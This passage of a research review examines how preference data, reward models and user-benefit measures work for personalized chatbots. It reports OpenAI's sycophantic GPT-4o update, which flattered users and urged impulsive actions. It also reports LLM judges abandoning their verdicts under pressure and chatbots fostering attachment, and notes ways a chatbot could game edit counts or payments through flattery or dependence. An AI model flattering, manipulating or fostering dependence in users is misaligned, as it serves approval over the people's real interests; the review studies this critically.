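The stockings were the same, so something arbitrary had to decide this choice, and the experiment doesn't tell us how much position matters when the options differ. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes the usual lesson that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is about. A shopper may know which pair she prefers without knowing why. Training a reward model on choices requires only the preference, so bad explanations are a bigger problem for benchmarks built from statements.

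People can also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. The writers' attitudes shifted, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting PRISM-X participants' agreement that their old instructions still represented them.

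### Swapped faces and swapped answers

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

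Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised this to at most 26 percent. Participants explained swapped choices in as much detail and with as much confidence as real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". In another study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice.

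In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the trick to chatbot answers. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. After half of their choices, they were shown one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and explained why it was better. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

The annotators missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 annotators missed all four of theirs. One annotator had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

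These results are good evidence that people remember their choices poorly and can easily justify ones they didn't make. They don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone could prefer the clearer of two answers every time and still fail to notice that the page now shows the other one, especially when she can't see them side by side. An experimenter would have to show her the same pair again to find out whether her choice was stable.

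Many annotators apparently remembered something about the answer they had picked, which is some evidence that their choices had a basis. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the content of the original answer, although the annotator did not report a swap. The explanation matched the substitute in 42 cases and was too vague to match either answer in 71. Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

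The swaps also happened after the annotators had chosen. An ordinary annotation platform would already have recorded their actual choices, so a missed swap would not put a wrong label into the training data. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent produce the same corrupted signal as people who don't notice, but that is true only if the platform mixes up the answers.

Whether people notice a mismatch may also depend on things other than preference. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected faces they had wanted if they had reached those faces through an incorrect action. These false rejections then changed their later preferences. Because believing that you chose something can affect what you choose next, researchers who test whether choices repeat should hide people's earlier answers from them.

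Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu had 15 models choose an answer, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, but they could check their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Most models gave in when the experimenter named their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4 percent across 13 models. A benchmark's judge normally faces no such pressure, so this last result matters more for judges that discuss their verdicts with someone.

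### Random mistakes in training and test labels

A reward model can still learn from people's choices even if some of them are random. Wu tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on part of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then measuring accuracy on test pairs with their original labels. With 30 percent of the labels swapped, a small reward model still ordered more than 61 percent of the test pairs correctly, a drop of only 4.5 percentage points. At 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell to chance.

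The reward margin, or the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster. It halved when Wu swapped about 16 percent of the labels for the small model and 33 percent for a larger one. Accuracy and margin behave differently because of how random swaps affect the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer answer A with probability P, and a share s of the labels is swapped, the training data will favor A with probability

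P′ = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

Suppose A leads by two points, so P is 0.88. With s = 0.3, P′ is 0.65, equivalent to a lead of about 0.6 points. A still scores higher, as it would for any s below 0.5. With unlimited data, the swaps would shrink the margins without changing the order of any pair.

Wu presents the small drop in accuracy as a failure to detect corrupted labels. It also means that the model still ranks answers nearly as accurately, which is good for anyone who mainly needs rankings. The lost margin can still matter when a developer uses the size of the score, as in reinforcement learning. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers, and found that their picks improved less as corruption increased. A reward model trained on clean labels graded the picks, so this test measures agreement with that model, not with people.

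Mistakes concentrated on close pairs did much more damage. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People probably do waver most on close pairs, but someone who can't decide would pick each answer about half the time. Wu reversed every label in the group, so this test exaggerates the harm from ordinary indecision.

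Personalized models have less protection against random mistakes because they have far fewer labels per person. If a share s of labels is randomly swapped, the amount of data needed to detect a weak preference grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2s)². A researcher needs about 2.8 times as many choices when 20 percent of labels are swapped as when none are, and about 6.3 times as many when 30 percent are. A pooled model trained on 160,800 pairs has enough data to make up for this, unlike a model that learns a person's tastes from 15 pairs.

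Random mistakes in the test labels also lower the measured accuracy, by the same formula as mismatches between statements and choices. With 30 percent of the test labels swapped, a model that orders 70 percent of pairs correctly would score 58 percent. Adding test pairs would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 70 percent.

### Judging the same answers again

Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same or similar exchanges more than once, though the designers had not planned a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20 percent), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

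They then examined 44 of these inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One participant had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, four confusion or inattention, and only one a real but unsettled opinion.

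This classification can't show how often people lack preferences, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. It also relies on their judgment of what someone could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges, such as greetings, as having no preference behind them, largely because they thought nobody could have a stable opinion about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

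People can also rate answers inconsistently but choose between them consistently. PRISM participants rated opening answers next to one another, so the same reply could look better beside weaker alternatives. A person might give it 50 one day and 80 the next but rank it above the same competitor both times, which would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged.

Dropping inconsistent people from a dataset can shift the results in a particular direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If the same happened with preferences, dropping inconsistent people would make a benchmark cleaner but also change which users it represents.

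*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a proper repeat test. Participants built a profile of personal memories from their ChatGPT accounts, then compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked before. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to relevant memories and one without. Participants did not clearly favor the personalized answers. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7 percent of the time and the one without 41.9 percent, and otherwise rated the two about the same.

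Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They repeated their choice 73.9 percent of the time when they had originally called one answer "much" better and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly" better.

This sample is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could be from about 57 to 79 percent, and repeated judgments by the same ten people make it more uncertain. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. PRISM-X's larger sample doesn't help much because its participants gave their matching ratings and payment bids in a single sitting.

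### From agreement to a noise ceiling

A repeat test can be used to estimate the noise ceiling. Suppose a person has a usual favorite in each pair and picks it with probability q. If the two choices are independent, they agree when she picks her favorite both times or the other answer both times:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

With 68 percent agreement, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so q is 0.8. A model that always predicted her usual favorite would match 80 percent of her individual choices, and no model could be expected to do better.

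The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a person's two choices can differ when either one is unusual, while a perfect model always predicts the person's usual choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* overlooks this when it describes its reward model's 72.8 percent accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the repeat consistency of 73.9 percent. By the formula, the ceiling for those pairs is about 85 percent, so the model could still improve by about 12 points.

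However, the formula assumes that all pairs are equally firm. Suppose instead that people are certain about 36 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64 percent. They would again agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the best possible accuracy would also be only 68 percent. Real pairs probably fall somewhere between these two cases:

| Original judgment | Same answer preferred again | Ceiling if every pair is equally firm | Ceiling if each pair is either certain or a coin toss |
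|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 71% | 59% |
| Much better | 73.9% | 85% | 74% |
| All | 68.0% | 80% | 68% |

The ceiling could be higher because participants could answer "about the same" on the second occasion, and such a tie would count as a failure to repeat their choice. If half of the 24 mismatches were ties, participants would have repeated their choice in 51 of the remaining 63 comparisons, or 81 percent, and q would be about 0.89. But some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make their choices look more stable than they were.

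The ceiling also means that noisy choices make statements look less accurate than they are. When q is 0.8, even a statement that always identified the person's usual favorite would match only 80 percent of choices. If the errors are independent, a statement that matched 60 percent of choices would be right about the usual favorite 67 percent of the time, so the correction in this example is modest.

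A benchmark builder can raise the ceiling by asking people to judge each pair more than once. If a person with q = 0.8 judged each pair on three separate occasions, the majority of her choices would match her usual favorite about 90 percent of the time. This triples the number of judgments, but only the test pairs need it. Repeating even a small random subset of them would give an estimate of the ceiling, which could then be compared with the model's score.

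### Scoring a user with another user's model

Everyone may reliably prefer the same answers, so consistent choices are not necessarily personal. Eldagla and colleagues therefore compared predictions from each user's own vector with predictions from a random stranger's.

Both vectors include the component that all users share, so a model can't score better on this test just by predicting which answers people like in general. The test is also quite sensitive because, if tastes differ, a person's own vector should improve predictions and the stranger's should make them somewhat worse. The gap between the two should therefore be larger than the gain over a pooled model.

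The gap averaged 40 percentage points with synthetic users, against roughly zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the training penalty on personal deviations explained this result by making all the vectors nearly identical. When they removed the penalty on Community Alignment, the personal deviations still did not improve predictions. They also froze the shared component and learned deviations for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs each. Accuracy was never higher than with the shared vector alone, and with 5 pairs it was 1.2 points lower.

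The shared component was very repeatable. When the researchers split 941 users into two groups and trained a model on each, the first group's shared vector predicted the second group's choices with 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the second group's own vector. So the choices contain information, but most of what this method could extract from them was common to both groups.

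The synthetic users were easier to learn from than real people, though, because they never changed their minds and the researchers left out pairs on which these users were nearly indifferent. If real people pick their usual favorite only 80 percent of the time, each choice provides roughly 36 percent as much information about a weak preference as a consistent choice would. The 225 pairs from a typical Community Alignment user would then provide as much information as about 81 consistent ones, and the 15 from a typical PRISM user as much as about five. Inconsistent choices could also explain the near-zero split-half correlations in PRISM.

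### Personal rankings of chatbots

Another study seems to find the opposite, that people's preferences differ enormously. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked up to 20 chatbots separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then correlated each user's ranking with the ranking based on everyone's votes.

When Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation was only 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57 percent of users. They conclude that aggregate rankings are actively misleading for many people. But when they used Elo ratings on the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43.

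Such a large difference between two analyses of the same votes suggests a problem with the method. Users submitted an average of 59 different questions each. If each question produced one vote and the votes were spread evenly over 20 chatbots, each chatbot would appear in only about six comparisons per user. With the minimum of 25 votes, it would appear in two or three.

The Bradley-Terry model works badly with so few comparisons unless the researcher adds a penalty. If a chatbot wins its only comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite, so one lucky win can put it at the top of the ranking. Elo starts every chatbot at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a single win has a limited effect. This probably explains much of the difference between the two correlations.

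Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths individual preferences toward the aggregate, and that people may differ even more than the 0.43 implies. But each person's Elo ratings use only that person's votes. Elo pulls the chatbots' ratings toward equality, which by itself would not make one person's ranking resemble everyone else's.

Sparse data could account for much of the remaining disagreement too. Suppose all users had identical tastes, and the chatbots' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A win rate based on six comparisons has a random error of about 20 points, so the expected correlation between one user's results and the true win rates would be

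10 / √(10² + 20²) ≈ 0.45

That is about what the Elo ratings show, and it requires no difference in taste. If the true win rates varied by 15 points, the expected correlation would be 0.6, and some of the gap would need another explanation. That explanation might still not be taste, because a programmer and a novelist who ask different questions could rank the chatbots differently even if they agreed about every answer.

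The researchers also predicted users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their questions. For Elo ratings, this reduced the average error by 35 percent compared with giving everyone the average ratings. But they tested the prediction model on only 18 users and chose its design by its performance on those same users, so some of the improvement is probably luck, as with the best-epoch results in LiteraryTaste.

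Researchers could use the existing votes to help settle the question. They could simulate 115 users who all share the aggregate ranking, give each one the same comparisons as a real user, and see how low the correlations fall by chance. They could also split each person's votes in half and rank the chatbots from each half. If one half predicted the other no better than a stranger's votes did, the personal rankings would mostly be noise.

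## Measuring benefit by users' own writing, payments and later outcomes

People can consistently make choices that don't benefit them. For example, a student may take the full solution from a chatbot every evening and learn little. To find out whether a personalized chatbot helps its users, a developer could compare its text with what they write themselves, see whether they will pay to use it, or check how they are doing some weeks later. These methods all take more time or money than recording clicks, and a chatbot can do well on any of them without helping anyone.

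### Titles that researchers wrote themselves

Pref-LaMP, the benchmark from *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, uses the titles that researchers gave their own papers as ground truth. A language model writes a title for an abstract, and the test measures how closely it resembles the real one. Pref-LaMP also has ordinary preference pairs, in which the correct answer is the real title and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. Having both tests made it possible to check whether a reward model that recognizes someone's title also helps a language model write one.

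To do this, they let the reward model steer the language model as it wrote. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the steering method takes the most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(v | x, y) + λ r(v | x, y, u)

where v is the token, x is the prompt, y is the text so far, π is the language model's probability for v, r is the reward model's score for user u, and λ sets how much the reward counts. This is much cheaper than training a separate chatbot for every user. But reward models usually learn from finished answers, and here they have to score half a sentence.

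Policy accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher total on the score that steers the writing. On a set of Reddit summaries with simple style preferences, a method called LoRE had a reward-model accuracy of 82.6 percent and a policy accuracy of about 81 percent. Another method, MPU, had a reward-model accuracy of 76.8 percent but a policy accuracy of only 50 to 55 percent. The language models reached 62 to 65 percent without a reward model.

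The two kinds of accuracy had a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31 on this dataset, depending on the size of the language model. If a developer chose the more accurate of two reward models, it would also have the higher policy accuracy only 54 to 66 percent of the time. The correlations were similarly weak on PRISM. The Reddit comparison covers only eight methods, and eight methods in random order would produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.31 more than a quarter of the time. There could be no relationship between the two accuracies, or a moderately strong one. The PRISM figures are also noisy because the main analysis used a single test pair per user. The pooled reward model scored 77.9 percent on those pairs and 64.5 percent on the full test set.

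The next table gives results on Pref-LaMP for a language model with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated title shares with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| LoRE (personalized) | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg (personalized) | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.9 |
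| Random examples from the user's past papers | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Most similar examples from the user's past papers | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRE, but steering with it produced titles that were no closer to the real ones. The similar ROUGE scores suggest that steering had little effect on the titles, regardless of what the reward model had learned about the person. This is a good reason to distrust this kind of steering, but it is weaker evidence about using a reward model to pick the best of several finished drafts, which the study left out because that method is slow.

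The pairs also depend little on personal taste, as the pooled model's 85 percent shows. A title has to fit its abstract, so a model can often reject another paper's title without any information about the author.

The most successful method, also one of the simplest, put eight examples from the user's past papers into the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract. It beat the best reward model by 2.9 points, although it did not help the smallest language model. But the comparison did not test examples from a different researcher. Another person's titles in the same field would also show the language model the usual length and technical terms, so part of the gain may not depend on whose papers were used.

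Evaluating with the reward models themselves would have been badly misleading. The pooled model scored the title it had guided above the unguided one 99.9 percent of the time, but its guidance raised ROUGE by only half a point.

### Whether resembling a user's writing is a benefit

Word overlap is a crude measure of resemblance. Suppose a paper is titled "Small Models Learn Fast from Few Examples". A generated title with "Slowly" in place of "Fast" shares six of the seven words and scores 86, but it reverses the finding. "Compact Networks Need Little Training Data" scores zero and might be a good title. Pref-LaMP also uses BERTScore, which compares meaning, and the retrieved examples scored highest on that measure too.

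Text that closely matches the meaning of what a user wrote herself may still not help her. Someone may ask a chatbot for a title because she doesn't like the ones she writes, and a chatbot that imitated her would reproduce her jargon and habitual mistakes. But she spent longer on her published titles than an annotator spends on a pair of answers, and she put her name to them. A user's own writing is probably a good standard for text that has to sound like that person, such as an email or a speech, but it is a poor standard for explanations and advice, which people usually request because they couldn't have written them.

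### What users change in a draft

An edit is more specific than a past text because it concerns a draft the user received. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyzes several ways to learn from edits, which its subtitle calls "a medley of preference, supervision, and reward". Suppose a chatbot drafts a 100-word email, and the user deletes the greeting and rewrites two sentences. A developer can pair the edited email with the draft and treat the edited version as the preferred answer, which fits directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can also train the chatbot to imitate the edited email, or count the changes and give the draft a lower reward when there are more of them.

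The number of edits a user makes to a draft depends on both their taste and the facts the chatbot lacked. If the user changed 20 words and 15 of them were the time and place of a meeting, the count mostly measures what the chatbot couldn't have known. If the user changed nothing, they may have liked the draft, sent it in a hurry, or thrown it away and started again. A chatbot could also reduce the number of edits by writing drafts so vague that they contain nothing to correct.

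*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) tests learning from edits with GPT-4 in the role of the user. The researchers assign each source of documents a hidden preference, since a person may want a different style when writing to a friend than to a colleague. GPT-4 judges whether a draft satisfies the preference and edits it if it doesn't. The researchers can then check whether a method has recovered the preference. But the simulated user doesn't get tired or settle for a mediocre draft, so the test can't establish how much real people's edits reveal about their tastes.

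### Prices that people really pay

Participants in PRISM-X could exaggerate their bids without penalty. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure in which bidding honestly is the best strategy. The user states the highest price she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the random price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she buys nothing.

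Suppose a month's access is worth $6 to her, and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If she bids $4 and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. If she bids $8 and the price is $7, she has to pay $1 more than access is worth to her. When access is worth v and she bids b, her average gain is

∫₀ᵇ (v − p)/10 dp = (vb − b²/2)/10

where p is the random price. This is highest when b = v:

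| Bid | Average gain when access is worth $6 |
|---|---|
| $2 | $1.00 |
| $4 | $1.60 |
| $6 | $1.80 |
| $8 | $1.60 |
| $10 | $1.00 |

A bid that is wrong by $2 costs her only 20 cents on average, so the incentive to bid honestly gives her little reason to be precise. The procedure also works only if she understands it. Someone used to haggling may bid low out of habit.

A developer could let each user try a pooled and a personalized chatbot without revealing which is which. The user would bid on both, and a computer would randomly choose which one to offer for sale. The difference between the two bids would be an estimate of what personalization is worth to that user.

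Asking people what they would pay is easier than running real sales, but their answers tend to be higher than what people actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared the two and found that hypothetical payments were 21 percent higher on average. Reviews focused on environmental and other public goods have found stated payments about twice the real ones. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) covers 131 studies from fields including transport and medicine, so the problem affects more than one kind of product.

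If PRISM-X participants overstated all their bids by 21 percent, the true weekly difference between individual and pooled tuning would be about $0.08 instead of $0.10. The ranking of the chatbots could change if participants overstated their bids more for some chatbots than for others, for instance because one had just flattered them.

Payments also depend on income and on who benefits. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools they use. The median participant said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people named more than their estimated salary and because employers, not employees, get most of the value of the work. It suggests asking again with a real chance that participants lose their AI tools for a month.

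Even a real payment measures only what the buyer expects to get, so a chatbot that encouraged dependence could attract high bids.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that users can approve of a chatbot that serves them badly. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

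OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the company's test datasets, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

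This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it contains no figures. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal, because the company changed several things at once. It also didn't measure how users fared afterwards. Feedback did have some value, since it was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

A personalized reward model trained on such clicks could make the problem worse by learning which opinions each user likes to have confirmed. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

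### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that followed both approval and well-being over time. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which differed in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The versions that did this most joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user.

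The researchers controlled this trait by changing the numbers that the language model computes while it writes:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original set of numbers, v is a direction associated with relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose. The five versions had doses from −1, the coldest, to +1, the warmest, and a dose of 0 left the model unchanged. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without access to that person's earlier conversations.

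In the first session, participants rated the friendly chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A reward model trained on first impressions would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy a friendly chatbot later on. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between friendly and cold versions throughout the month, so asking whether an answer was helpful might have avoided this error.

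Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those who used friendly versions were 6 points sadder on average, and the gap grew over the month. Their interest in seeking AI companionship in the future was also 5.8 points higher. Yet people in all conditions felt less understood by the chatbot over time.

For 23 percent of participants, this sadness grew while their liking for the chatbot declined. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The classification is rough because it uses each person's trend over only four weekly reports of sadness.

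The researchers also tested for attachment by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44 percent did. The rate was highest at a moderately friendly setting, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, so friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

Friendly chatbots improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but had no detectable effect on emotional health over the month. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out large effects of friendliness on the average participant. We can't tell from these results whether using either kind of chatbot is better than using none, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the comparison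 group that had only one conversation. The health measures are also self-reports, although they come from established questionnaires on topics such as depression and loneliness.

The trial's memory condition comes closest to measuring the outcomes of a personalized assistant. Participants rated the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to earlier conversations and 33.0 when it did not. Access did not make the chatbot significantly more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. It did make the chatbot seem about 3 points more like a friend and 4.5 points more conscious. The researchers did not train a reward model for each person, and another method of personalization might have worked better than a record of past conversations.

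### Developers who felt faster

Users can misjudge a benefit as concrete as saving time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which METR researchers paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. After a programmer defined a task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools for it. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took and typically recorded their screens.

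The researchers calculated the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before the tasks, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. The 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, which leaves the size of the slowdown uncertain but excludes anything like the 20 percent saving they reported.

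The work may have felt easier with AI, which would also be a benefit, but participants claimed that AI saved them time. Their question was also harder than choosing between two answers, because they had to imagine how long a task would have taken under conditions they never experienced. The trial is therefore good evidence against asking users how much time a chatbot saved them, but much weaker evidence that people don't know which answer they prefer.

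METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

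Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain tasks because the researchers might forbid AI on them. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 4 of 20 hours, or 20 percent. If she holds back those four tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure the time spent on one task.

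Cheaper measures, such as surveys and transcript analysis, can overstate the benefit of AI. In METR's 2026 survey, the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people claimed a tenfold increase or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from transcripts of its own staff using a coding agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true benefit because people may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

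Activity can also rise faster than results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI coding tools raised programmers' productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A chatbot developer who counted lines of code as a benefit to the user would have missed the reviewers' extra work.

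METR's latest design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had the same task of making a training script run faster. METR gave everyone eight hours and randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But a single task can't establish how much the newer model would help with other work.

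### What it would take to test a personalized assistant

The measures differ in how much they cost, how long they take and how a chatbot or its developer could exploit them:

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Delay | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the user's own writing | Style and content the user once chose | Very low if the texts exist, apart from privacy | None | Copy the user's stock phrases |
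| Edits | What the user bothered to fix | Low, since users edit anyway | Minutes | Write drafts with little to correct |
| Real payment | What the user expects access to be worth | Real sales and clear instructions | Days or weeks, to allow a proper trial | Flatter users or encourage dependence |
| Well-being questionnaires | How users feel about their lives | Thousands of hours of participants' time | Weeks or months | Report only the most favorable questionnaire |
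| Performance on set tasks | Speed or quality of work | Skilled labor, about $74,000 in pay for METR's first trial | Hours to weeks | Choose tasks that suit the chatbot |

None of these measures would easily replace the labels on thousands of answer pairs. A user's emotional health after a month depends on hundreds of answers and on much else, so a reward model can't learn from it which of two replies was better. Outcomes are more useful for comparing whole chatbots, such as one tuned with a personalized reward model and one tuned with a pooled model.

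Even that comparison would need many people if the outcome is general well-being. With an interval of about ±0.05 standard deviations, the trial by Kirk and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 0.07. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly twice as many participants, and the effect of personalization could well be smaller than that.

A narrower outcome would be easier to detect. Researchers could recruit students who have said whether they want hints or full solutions, and randomly assign each one a pooled tutor, a tutor tuned to their own statements and choices, or a tutor tuned to another student's. All three tutors would use the same underlying language model and give answers of about the same length. A week later, the students would solve similar problems without a tutor. If students whose tutor was tuned to them did better than those whose tutor was tuned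 to someone else, personal information would have helped them learn. Comparing them with students who used the pooled tutor would show whether personalized tutoring was more effective than pooled tutoring.
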